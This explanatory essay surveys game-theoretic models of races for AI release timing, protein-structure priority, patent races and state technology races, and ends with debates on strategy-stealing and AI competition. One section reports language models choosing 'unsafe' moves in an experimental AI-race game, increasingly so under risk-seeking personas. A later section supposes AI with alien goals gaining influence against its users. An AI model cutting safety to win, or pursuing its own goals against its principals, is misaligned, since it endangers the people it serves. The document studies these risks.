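*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, preprint, March 2026) applies the preemption game to two AI companies whose systems become better and safer the longer the companies develop them. In Qi's main example, the first to release captures 70% of users and the second gets the other 30%. Quality is again 1 − e^(−t), and payoffs are discounted at 10% per period. The companies ignore the harm an unfinished system does to society. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by contrast, a disaster would end both firms' profits.

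A company with no rival would release at t = 2.40, and the best release date for society is t = 2.64. Leading and following give a company the same payoff at t = 0.38, when quality is only 32%. These figures are correct, but several of Qi's conclusions do not follow from them.

Qi concludes that both companies release at 0.38, but this is not an equilibrium. They would split the users and get about 0.15 each, while either could get 0.21 by letting the other go first and releasing at 2.40. The equilibrium is Fudenberg and Tirole's, in which one company releases at 0.38 and the other at 2.40. Qi cites the cluster of major AI releases in November 2025 as striking confirmation of the model, but the model implies a long gap between releases. On Qi's measure, social welfare is 0.71 at best, −0.59 if both release at 0.38, and 0.06 if they stagger their releases, so staggering roughly halves the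 loss from competition.

The preprint's most surprising claim, that a compulsory waiting period makes AI systems worse, is mistaken. A company would have to announce that its system was finished, freeze it, and wait for a fixed time before releasing it. Qi argues that companies would announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait, and so freeze worse systems. But the wait delays the leader's and the follower's payoffs by the same amount, which shrinks both by the same factor. The payoffs are therefore still equal at 0.38, so the companies would announce when they would otherwise have released, and their systems would come out later but be no worse. Qi shows in the appendix that this factor cancels out, but then states the opposite result.

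Qi's case for a minimum quality standard is sound if the standard is high enough. If a regulator forbids release before time 2.64, both companies release then, since neither gains by waiting longer. But a weak standard can leave welfare lower than having no standard. If meeting the standard takes until time 0.65, both companies release then, because half the users at that point are worth more than 30% of them later, and welfare is −0.06.

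Qi also finds that the first release comes earlier when there are more competitors. With three companies, if the leader still takes 70% and the other two share the rest, leading and following become equally good at about 0.17 instead of 0.38. This result depends on the leader keeping the same share however many rivals it has.

Finally, Qi considers voluntary commitments, in which each company binds itself not to release before a date it announces. Qi argues that both could choose a late date. Suppose B commits to wait until 2.40. If A does the same, they split the users and A gets 0.36. If A makes no commitment and releases just before 2.40, it takes 70% of the users and gets 0.50. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to commit unless its commitment lapses when A refuses to make the same one.

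## What scientists and players in experiments do

Scientists also have to choose between speed and quality, because whoever publishes a discovery first gets most of the credit. A researcher with a promising result can spend another six months improving it or publish before somebody else does. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models two researchers who have breakthroughs at random times and keep them secret. Each decides how long to let an idea mature without knowing whether the other has already had a breakthrough. The ideas improve predictably with time, unlike the inventions in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, which improve by luck.

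Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, use a simpler version, in which the second to publish still gets some credit. A researcher believes that a rival is working on the same project with probability g, and that the rival started at most a time Δ earlier or later. Let w be the winner's share of the credit, l the loser's, and r the discount rate. In equilibrium, each researcher publishes when the percentage growth rate of quality has fallen to

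r + (g/2Δ) × (w − l) / [w − (g/2)(w − l)].

The second term is the rate at which waiting reduces the credit a researcher can expect. It adds to the loss rate that an actor with no rival faces. Researchers publish sooner if a rival is likely, if the two probably started at about the same time, or if winning is worth much more than losing.

Suppose A and B are in this position. The leader gets an 80% share, and delay itself causes no losses. Decision quality starts at zero and closes 63% of the remaining gap to 100% each century. Each is sure that the other is deliberating, but knows only that the other's start was within a century of its own. Both then deliberate for 98 years and reach a quality of 62.5%. If they know each other's starting date to within 50 years, they stop after 61 years, at 45%. If they can watch each other and preempt at any moment, the first locks in after 29 years, at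 25%.

Doubling a project's value doubles both what a researcher gains and what the researcher risks by waiting, so the value does not appear in the formula and changes the timing only by attracting rivals. Hill and Stein therefore predict that scientists will do their worst work on the most important questions, because those draw the most competitors.

Bobtcheff and colleagues found that in equilibrium the researcher who makes discoveries faster also lets them mature longer, presumably because a slower rival is less likely to have had the same idea yet. If that holds for A and B, the more capable one has less reason to rush.

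### Races to solve protein structures

Hill and Stein tested their prediction on structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them, fits a model of the molecule to the resulting pattern, and deposits the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive calculates or checks several measures of quality, including how detailed the X-ray data are and how well the model fits them. Hill and Stein combined three of these measures into an index. Researchers cannot inflate the scores, which reflect how well a team did the work, regardless of how much interest there is in the protein.

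Hill and Stein measured a project's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite it, using only what a team could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the species it came from and how many papers had already discussed it. The prediction accounts for about 18% of the variation in citation ranks. They counted a project as a race if a second team had already deposited a matching structure by the time the first team's structure became public.

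Hill and Stein then looked at 16,215 proteins that university and company teams were the first to solve, comparing those at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. About 6% of the low-potential projects were races, and the share was nearly four percentage points higher among the high-potential ones. Projects typically took 1.8 years, and teams finished the high-potential ones about two and a half months sooner. The high-potential projects were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the drop from the 50th to the 24th percentile on a bell curve. Quality was also lower when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead researcher, so careless researchers choosing important proteins cannot explain the whole gap.

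Important proteins might be harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, shrinks the estimate by only about a tenth, but size does not capture every kind of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore compared other teams with structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded and aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other teams, so they have less reason to race. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall with potential equally steeply for both kinds of team.

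Quality fell as potential rose in both groups, but more steeply among the teams with more reason to race. The difference between the slopes implies that competition lowers the quality of high-potential structures by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the time to complete them by more than four months. Hill and Stein consider this a conservative estimate, since the genomics groups may compete a little too.

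The comparison isolates the effect of competition only if hidden difficulty rises with importance by the same amount in both groups. That is uncertain, because the genomics groups worked on smaller and less-studied proteins. The measure of speed is also rough, because it starts when a team collects its X-ray data. It therefore misses the time spent growing crystals, and it includes time spent writing a paper. The genomics groups took about a year less on average and still produced better structures, so a short interval doesn't by itself indicate rushed work.

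A survey experiment avoids these problems by assigning competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Respondents expected to finish in 17 months if their version of the question said that a rival was unlikely, and in 11 months if it said that one was likely. The group facing a likely rival scored only 3.4% lower on an index of six planned precautions, such as repeating key experiments. Researchers in other sciences also said they would hurry. But the project was imaginary, only about one in ten of the biologists contacted replied, and respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they would cut corners.

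### A race between paid players

Theorists have long modelled companies that cut safety to win a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in that position. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

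An unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more in its round than a safe one, whatever the other player did. But the winner of the race could suffer a setback and lose everything, a risk that losing players did not face. The probability of a setback was the fraction of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

As in the preemption games, these rules strongly reward getting just ahead of the other player. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose safe get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright and can expect about 99 points even when the maximum risk is 90%, because one unsafe move in nine carries only a 10% chance of a setback. The other player gets 8.6 points.

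Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting data, that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They did not. Nor did a player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, predict unsafe play. The researchers later added the 10% version, in which people were somewhat less careful. Their theoretical model, in which successful strategies spread by imitation, implies a much sharper response to danger. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, give its predictions for players who reliably imitate success:

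| Maximum risk to the winner | Unsafe moves, model | Unsafe moves, people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

To fit what people did, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that players imitate success only weakly and often try strategies at random. Even the modest difference between the 10% version and the others is uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant in later rounds once the analysis allows for players' backgrounds. Those backgrounds differed between versions, with South Africans making up 69% of players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version.

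The rival's last move predicted a player's behaviour better than the level of risk did. The odds that a player would make an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. This resembles behaviour in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where many people copy the other player's last choice. Fernández Domingos and Han found the pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn that it does not prove one move caused the next.

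The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, is weaker. Trailing players were more likely to choose unsafe when both players had just been safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimates suggest that trailing players were less likely to choose unsafe. Trailing players may also take risks for reasons other than fear of losing. Someone who expects to lose can make unsafe moves for the extra 1.4 points a round, worth about three pence, with no danger of a setback.

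### The same race between language models

Pham and colleagues gave this game to seven AI language models, with the same three risk levels. They also extended it to races with three, four or five players. No new people took part, so the comparison with people uses 340 records from the original two-player experiment.

In the first five rounds of two-player races, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human rate.

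The "extreme policies" in the study's subtitle are narrow and repetitive ways of playing. Pham and colleagues used a program that found eleven common patterns of moves across all the records. People showed all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three mostly safe patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. A policy can also be extreme in how it responds to danger. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which was closer to the theoretical prediction than people's play was.

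Some of this contrast comes from comparing many people with repeated runs of one model. A single person who played 60 times might look repetitive too. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the player. Giving a model the most risk-seeking personality instead of the most cautious one raised its rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A low rate under neutral instructions is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do for a government or company that told it to win.

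Adding players did not steadily increase unsafe play. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. These were small trials of two models, and changing the number of players also changed the payoffs.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game, but they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. It is unclear whether the seven tracked the race more accurately, so some of their choices may reflect mistakes about the game more than strategy.

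### From proteins and small prizes to lasting values

The protein study is the better guide to A and B, because the scientists had careers at stake and Hill and Stein could measure the quality of their work. Hill and Stein expect similar results in other fields if researchers agree on which projects matter, if they lose a lot by coming second, and if more time reliably produces better work. A and B would probably meet the first two conditions, since both want the resources and the first to act may take most of them. The third is doubtful, because A, unlike a protein team, may have no data to check its conclusions against. If A would have used the extra time badly, a race harms it less than the protein results suggest.

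Scientists also race for a smaller advantage than the one A and B may face. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that papers by teams that come second receive 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). If citations were the only reward, the leader's share would be about 56%. But scientists expected a loss of 59%, according to a passage from the same article quoted by iSchools, which corresponds to a leader's share of 71%. In a race like A and B's with visible progress, a true share of 56% would destroy about 12% of the value, and a share of 71% about 42%. Rivals who overestimate the penalty for coming second could therefore do much of the damage that a larger real penalty would cause.

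Scientists can also correct a rushed protein structure. Hill and Stein found that later deposits close about three-quarters of the quality gap, although the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average. They estimate the total cost of this repeat work at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. Nobody could redo a lock-in, and knowing this might make A more careful than a biologist, but it would also make losing to B more frightening. We can't tell from the protein data which effect would be stronger.

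The games are further from the case of A and B. The prize was worth £2, and the whole session took about 20 minutes. The players were strangers who could not talk to each other, while governments and companies can negotiate and inspect each other. A safe move was slower but taught the player nothing, so the experiment did not test whether people will give up a lead to think. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas a bad choice of values could hurt everyone. The tendency to match a rival may still carry over, and it could spread caution as well as haste.

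Hill and Stein recount that structural biologists used to announce when they had crystallised a protein, and other teams would usually leave them to solve its structure. This removed the fear of preemption at the stage where extra time mattered most. As the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained, the community could no longer enforce the rule, and researchers became secretive. Some journals now try to reduce the penalty for coming second by promising to judge a paper the same way even if a rival has just published similar results.

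## Patent races and when a leader can afford to wait

A team of biologists that hurries may still lose the race, because its crystals may fail or a rival may get lucky. Most preemption games in which actors choose when to move leave out luck, so an actor that moves early enough is certain to go first. In a *patent race*, each firm chooses how much effort to make rather than a date. More effort makes an early discovery more likely, but the firm that makes less effort may still win.

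For A and B, effort means anything that speeds up lock-in but reduces deliberation, such as moving their best people from moral questions to weapons. Some patent race models also let one side build up a lead, so they bear on whether an actor that is ahead can safely use part of its lead to deliberate.

### Paying for a better chance of winning

In the simplest contest, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the prize is worth V, a player who spends x while its rivals together spend X can expect V × x/(x + X) − x. It should keep spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × X/(x + X)² = 1. If n identical rivals all do this, each spends

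V(n − 1)/n².

| Number of rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each gains on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |

Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize competing for it, yet each has the same even chance of winning as if both had made only a token effort.

Suppose A and B compete like this when the leader gets 80% of the resources and the follower gets 20%. They are fighting over the difference of 60%, so each makes an effort worth 15% of the resources and ends up with 35% on average. In the preemption race with the same shares, each got only 20%. Luck halves the loss because a little more effort only slightly improves the chance of winning, whereas in the preemption race, moving a moment earlier secured the leader's whole share.

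### What another rival does to effort

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, models firms that each pay for research once, at the start. This payment buys a constant hazard rate of discovery, and a firm's chance of winning is its share of the total hazard rate. If the hazard rate is proportional to spending and nobody discounts the future, the model is the same as the contest above. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, give more general conditions under which patent races and contests are strategically equivalent. Each firm in Loury's model spends less when it has more rivals, because its spending is less likely to win the prize.

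Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, got the opposite result by changing one assumption, so that firms keep paying until one of them makes the discovery. A firm that wins today gains the prize minus what it could have expected from staying in the race. Adding a rival lowers that expectation, which makes winning today more valuable, so each firm works harder.

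To compare the two, suppose the prize is worth 1, there is no discounting, and a firm's annual hazard rate is the square root of what it spends. If firms pay at the start, each spends 12.5% of the prize with two firms and 9.4% with four. If they pay as they go, each spends 11% of the prize per year with two firms and 18% with four. Each firm's total spending still falls in the pay-as-they-go case, because the race lasts about 7 months on average with four firms instead of 18 with two.

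In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) studied the speed of research across a whole industry. They found that competition in research brings more innovation, possibly more than is best for society, and that firms may work too fast while taking too few risks. According to Lee and Wilde, Loury likewise concluded that when the number of firms is fixed, each spends more on R&D than is socially optimal.

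A third competitor would make A hurry more if A gives up deliberation for as long as the race lasts, but would make it invest less if its main sacrifice is a single large investment at the start.

### When the laggard gives up

No firm in these models ever pulls ahead, because past research doesn't improve its current chances. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models races in which past research does help. In its first example, a firm's hazard rate of discovery grows with the time it has spent on research, and the prize is large enough to make the race profitable for one firm but not for two that both persist to the end.

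A firm that starts even slightly earlier than its rival then faces no competition. Both firms can foresee that the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival that never quits. The follower would have to quit then, so it does better to quit immediately, although it might have made the discovery first if it had stayed. Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races without luck in 1985 and also found that a tiny lead could be decisive.

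A laggard competes again if it has some chance of *leapfrogging*, or becoming the favourite itself. If the research has two stages, for example, a firm with less experience may get lucky and finish the first stage before its rival, and the former leader may then quit.

Leapfrogging is also possible if firms learn of each other's progress late. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' examples, a firm can take one step or two in each period, and sees its rival's steps only when the period is over. Suppose one step costs 1, two steps in the same period cost 3, and the prize is worth 20. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are exactly level, each has an even chance. When the leader has one step left, the equilibrium is as follows:

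| Leader's advantage | What the firms do | Leader expects | Follower expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both take two steps | 7 | 7 |
| One step | Leader takes two steps 70% of the time; follower quits 80% of the time | 17 | 0 |
| Two steps or more | Leader takes one step; follower quits | 19 | 0 |

A leader two steps ahead can slow to the pace it would choose without a rival. A larger prize doesn't change this, but it makes tied firms race hard for longer.

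### How large a lead A would need

These firms gain nothing by pausing, but the same numbers show when A could stop to think. Suppose A stops with one step left. If A is two steps ahead, B can draw level by taking two steps before A notices, which costs B 3 and gives it a position worth 7. If A is three steps ahead, the same two steps leave B one step behind, in a position worth nothing, so B has no reason to start. A can then deliberate for as long as it likes, provided it would notice B's move after one period and resume the race at once. If each side learned of the other's moves twice as quickly, half the lead would be enough.

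Luck makes a lead less secure. Fudenberg and colleagues warn that a follower can still expect a profit if discovery is uncertain enough and news travels slowly enough. Their first example also depends on the race being unprofitable if both firms persist, which may not be true for B. If winning would bring B another 60% of all the resources within human reach, even a 5% chance of winning is worth 3% of those resources, probably much more than B would spend on the race.

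*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds luck to a race in which both sides respond to each other's progress. In this model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes. For example, suppose the prize goes to the first player to win two rounds, and each round is a contest like the one at the start of this section. If the players have won a round each, both spend 25% of the prize on the deciding round. If one player is a round ahead, the leader spends 14% of the prize on the next round and the follower spends 5%.

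The follower still has a one-in-eight chance of winning, but its expected gain after costs is only 1.6% of the prize. Even if it wins the next round, it must still fight a costly deciding round. The leader has more to lose if the follower catches up, so it works three times as hard. On these numbers, A's lead would let it work less hard than in an even race, but it couldn't stop.

*Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested Harris and Vickers's theory and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were moderately behind, and followers did not give up as the theory predicts when the gap widened. It would therefore be risky for A to relax on the assumption that B would quit.

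A follower that stays in the race may also change its methods. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* models two firms with different potential for innovation and finds that the follower is more likely to choose a risky line of research over a safer one that needs the same effort on average. The follower will probably stay behind if both firms use the same safe methods, so it has more to gain from a gamble. A failed gamble in a patent race mostly hurts the firm that takes it, but a government that gambles with a dangerous technology could hurt everyone.

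### Why a capable laggard is the dangerous one

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model that danger in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Two states are developing a technology that could give one of them a strategic advantage. Each can deploy the technology now or wait until it has learned how to reduce the risks, which both states share. Their choices depend on how far one leads the other and on their *enmity*, how much each would mind the other winning.

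A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let winning be worth 1 and a disaster 0, and let a rival's victory be worth 1 minus the enmity. While B is behind, it expects A to win if it waits. Suppose it is close behind, and deploying now would give it a 20% chance of winning and a 15% chance of causing a disaster. If neither happens, A wins. Deploying is then better for B if

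0.20 × enmity > 0.15 × (1 − enmity),

which is true when enmity is above 0.43. If B is far behind, its version of the technology is weaker and gives it only a 2% chance of winning. If it has caught up, it understands the technology better and can get the same 20% chance with a 2% risk of disaster, but it would also have an even chance of winning if both sides waited.

| B's position | Chance of winning by deploying now | Chance of disaster | B deploys if enmity is above |
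|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 2% | 15% | 0.88 |
| Close behind | 20% | 15% | 0.43 |
| Level with A | 20% | 2% | 0.18 |

When enmity is 0.3, B waits while it is behind and deploys once it is level, so catching up increases the risk. When enmity is 0.6, B deploys while it is close behind, and catching up cuts the risk from 15% to about 4% even if both sides then deploy. Falling far behind would remove the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that a laggard cuts corners if the states are highly adversarial and it is fairly close to the leader's level. Otherwise, it holds back unless it catches up.

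This limits what A can do with a moderate lead. If A uses it to deliberate while B is close behind and fears defeat, B may deploy something neither of them can control. To reduce this risk, A could try to extend its lead or make defeat less frightening to B. In the example, B would wait if A could credibly promise that defeat would leave B worse off by no more than 40% of what winning is worth.

Making the technology safer can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose enmity is 0.6 and B, still close behind, would have a 40% chance of causing a disaster if it deployed. B waits, because it would deploy only if the chance were below 30%. If researchers then reduce that chance to 25%, B deploys, and the risk rises from zero to 25%. Economists call this *risk compensation*. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that it can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety improvements when states are not yet using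 the most dangerous technologies. Once B is deploying, every further improvement reduces the risk.

Similarly, a partly reliable test of whether an AI system will keep the goals it was given might persuade B that locking in its values was finally safe enough. Whether such a test would do more harm than good depends on how close B already was to acting, which outsiders might not know.

### Whether it helps to know a rival's strength

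In these examples B knows how far behind it is, but real governments often have to guess. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies how much that matters. Each of two states has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety. The state with the higher performance wins and deploys the technology, and its safety level is the probability that deployment doesn't end in disaster. The payoffs are the same as in the example above.

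The winner depends on performance and on a parameter m, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call *decisiveness*. If A's performance is k_A and B's is k_B, A wins with probability

e^(m × k_A) / (e^(m × k_A) + e^(m × k_B)).

When m is zero, each side has an even chance of winning whatever it does. When m is very large, the side that performs slightly better almost always wins. When m is 6, a state can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65% by giving up 0.1 of safety.

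If the states know each other's capability and the better performer always wins, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.45, it chooses a safety of 0.5 if enmity is 0.9, and 0.9 if enmity is 0.5. It gives up just enough safety to stop the laggard from profitably overtaking it. If safety stands for decision quality, the formula shows how much thinking the leader's lead allows, and that the same lead allows more against a less hostile rival. This reading assumes the laggard also benefits when the leader chooses well.

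When two states are equally capable, neither has a lead it can trade for safety. Each chooses a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), again up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9 and m at 6, that is 0.37, so the race ends in disaster 63% of the time. At this level of enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues' equations imply that equal rivals choose full safety only if a state that cut its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to no more than about 56%. This condition is stricter than the one in their EA Forum summary, which suggests that even moderate uncertainty about how the technology will develop keeps close rivals from a race to the bottom.

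When capabilities are public, states compete less if they turn out to be far apart but cut corners if they turn out to be close. When capabilities are secret, most of the danger comes from weak states, which know they are weak and assume their rival is probably stronger. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with enmity at 0.9, secrecy is more dangerous than openness when m is below 6 and less dangerous when m is above 6. A race in which states don't know even their own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own, because a state that doesn't know it is weak has less reason to gamble.

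So publishing A's capability will probably calm B if A is far ahead, but it may provoke B if they are nearly level and small advantages decide the race. The model also fixes in advance what each side knows, so it doesn't cover a state that reveals its strength only when doing so helps it. If A could choose in this way, B might take A's silence as a sign of weakness.

Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb required. The United States then increased its spending, and the Manhattan Project's total cost reached 0.4% of GDP by 1944. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race that became more dangerous as luck mattered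 less. The war was also intensifying in those years, so greater certainty may explain only part of the increase in spending.

They use the American missile programme of the late 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with their own 40. This discovery should have slowed the build-up if its main cause had been a mistaken fear of being behind, but the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965.

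Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project also kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But by the time the project's leaders could see that Germany was losing, they had a nearly finished weapon and other reasons to want it.

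## Claiming resources now and deciding their use later

In every race so far, A has had to give up thinking time to get ahead of B. A may be able to avoid this by claiming as much as possible now and deciding later what to do with it. An actor can lock in ownership of a resource without committing to a use for it, and a resource such as a star system remains available while its owner deliberates.

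### AI systems that compete while people think

Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, proposed a version of this in 2021. Christiano worried that competition changes what people want as well as what they get, because it rewards them for becoming good at winning, for delegating to whichever AI is available first, and for adopting whatever ideology spreads best. A and B could protect their thinking by agreeing to stop competing, but the pause would have to cover both war and any economic growth that could later give one of them an edge. Christiano didn't dismiss a pause, but wanted something that could work sooner. In the proposal, A and B would keep competing while each tried to keep the competition from influencing its conclusions.

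Without AI, people can do this only by fighting now and reflecting afterwards, and years of fighting would change them. Christiano proposes delegating the fighting to AI. This works only if A has AI systems that do what A intends and are about as good as any others at making money, fighting and negotiating. If the most competitive systems have goals of their own, A's best way to beat B is to empower machines that will later compete with A.

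The machines must also gain resources that are useful for any goal. Energy, territory and money would help A whether it eventually chose to build cathedrals or to fill planets with wildlife. Christiano calls such resources "flexible influence".

While A thinks, its machines must protect it from propaganda as well as weapons. Once A has decided, they must hand over the resources they have gained or use them as A directs. With machines competing on its behalf, A's own efforts would make almost no difference to the competition, so A could ignore the competition and think at a comfortable pace. Christiano imagines people changing slowly, in familiar ways, while AI transforms the economy around them within decades.

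### Copying a rival's strategy

A can think slowly without falling behind only if its undecided machines compete as well as machines that already have a goal. Christiano (2019) named this premise in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, after a proof about board games. In some symmetrical games an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

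In Christiano's version, whatever an AI with alien goals could do to gain long-term influence, people with similar resources could do with similar success. If A starts with half the world's resources, it should end up with about half, whatever it turns out to want. In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants only paperclips. Both do the same things until the end, when the utilitarian creates happiness and the AI makes paperclips.

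Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that an AI that defers to its user's wishes will also defer to the user's mistakes. A rival's AI could use plans too subtle for A to understand, so A couldn't copy them. Christiano answered that A wouldn't have to approve each plan. A would tell its AI to gain resources and keep A in control of them, and the AI would know as much as any rival about which resources were worth having. If so, A has to trust an AI whose plans it can't follow, and the argument depends more on the premise that A can build machines that do what it intends.

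Christiano had already considered that people might care less about the distant future than an AI with alien goals would. He thought that people would lose a share of the future only once because of this, and would not be at a continuing disadvantage. Dai wasn't sure that the loss would happen only once, and objected that even a single loss could be large if people would conclude on reflection that they should have cared more. Christiano shared part of this worry, and added that people might hand their resources to an untrustworthy AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

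### Goals that are easier to compete for

A disadvantage that recurs every year is much worse than a single loss. Suppose A and B start with equal resources, and B's stock of machines grows by 10% a year. A's grows by 9%, because its machines spend some of their effort checking that each new generation still has the right goals. After a century B holds about 71% of the combined total, and after three centuries about 94%. If A had instead wasted a tenth of its resources once, at the start, and then grown as fast as B, it would have kept about 47% permanently.

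Carlsmith lists several reasons some values might be at such a disadvantage. An actor that won't lie or steal has fewer options, one that cares about fragile human bodies has more to defend, and one that doesn't mind its values drifting needn't spend resources preventing it. An actor that reflects less may also move faster, even if it is making mistakes by its own standards. This last case matters most for A, which is keeping its options open in order to reflect.

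The hardest competitors to bargain with would be what Carlsmith calls "locusts", which value growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser would hate to do that, so they could agree not to, but nobody can offer a locust anything it wants more. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require preventing or restraining such values, which he finds frightening because it could take a lot of central control.

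A may also refuse to copy a strategy because it cares about what happens if it loses. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning if both wait. Either could instead try to seize everything, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of a disaster that leaves nothing for anyone. B cares only about winning, so it would rather seize than wait. A values B's victory 70% as much as its own. If A moves first, seizing is worth 0.6 to it, waiting for B to seize is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and conceding everything to B is worth 0.7. A therefore concedes, although it could have used B's strategy first.

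The board-game proof doesn't cover this case, because in the board game one player's loss is always the other's gain. Copying may still work approximately if what A and B can lose together is small compared with what they are dividing.

### Persuasion, and thinking without competition

If A deliberated alone, it would miss what it could learn from talking to B. But B could use the same conversation to mislead A or play on its fears. Each would then have a reason to become smarter faster than the other, either to manipulate or to avoid being manipulated, so they would still be racing while they deliberated. Christiano credited Dai with much of this objection and had no clean answer. A and B could agree on rules against manipulation, or think separately for a long time and then meet. But by then either might have secretly become hostile, and the other couldn't easily tell.

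Competitors also lose resources when they reason badly. If A's share no longer depended on how well it reasoned, it could believe nonsense for a million years and still own half the universe. Christiano also raised this problem, and admitted often feeling grateful that competition would probably make some foolish habits obsolete.

Dai also asked whether people had ever learned to deliberate well without competitive pressure. European Enlightenment standards of reasoning spread largely because societies that held them conquered others, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match the living standards of those that held them. Beliefs, like clothes, also show which group a person belongs to, so without competitive pressure, standards of reasoning may drift as fashions do.

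Dai guessed that bad deliberation would destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that mistakes the wisest people alive could avoid would destroy about 10%, and that harder ones would destroy another 10%. Competition might halve the loss from the easier mistakes and would do little about the harder ones, so by these figures it would preserve about five percentage points of the potential value. Christiano saw little evidence that societies get permanently stuck in bad ways of thinking. Dai conceded that there was no direct evidence of permanent decline, but saw severe decline in recent public debate.

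Neither had data that could settle this. But in the race where the leader's share was 80%, haste destroyed 60% of the value, which is a large loss to accept for the sake of discipline, even on Dai's estimate. Christiano attributed most of the easier losses to people locking in a poor view before they could correct it, and was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment.

### Why racing for claims is still wasteful

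Suppose that all these objections fail, so that A and B can race for resources without any effect on their thinking. They may still lose as much as in the earlier preemption race, where the leader took 80% of the resources but gave up so much decision quality that it got only 0.2, the same as the follower. If the rivals can now use resources to move faster, the leader keeps 80% minus whatever it spent to be first. Being first is worth more than being second until that spending reaches 60% of the total, so each again ends up with 0.2.

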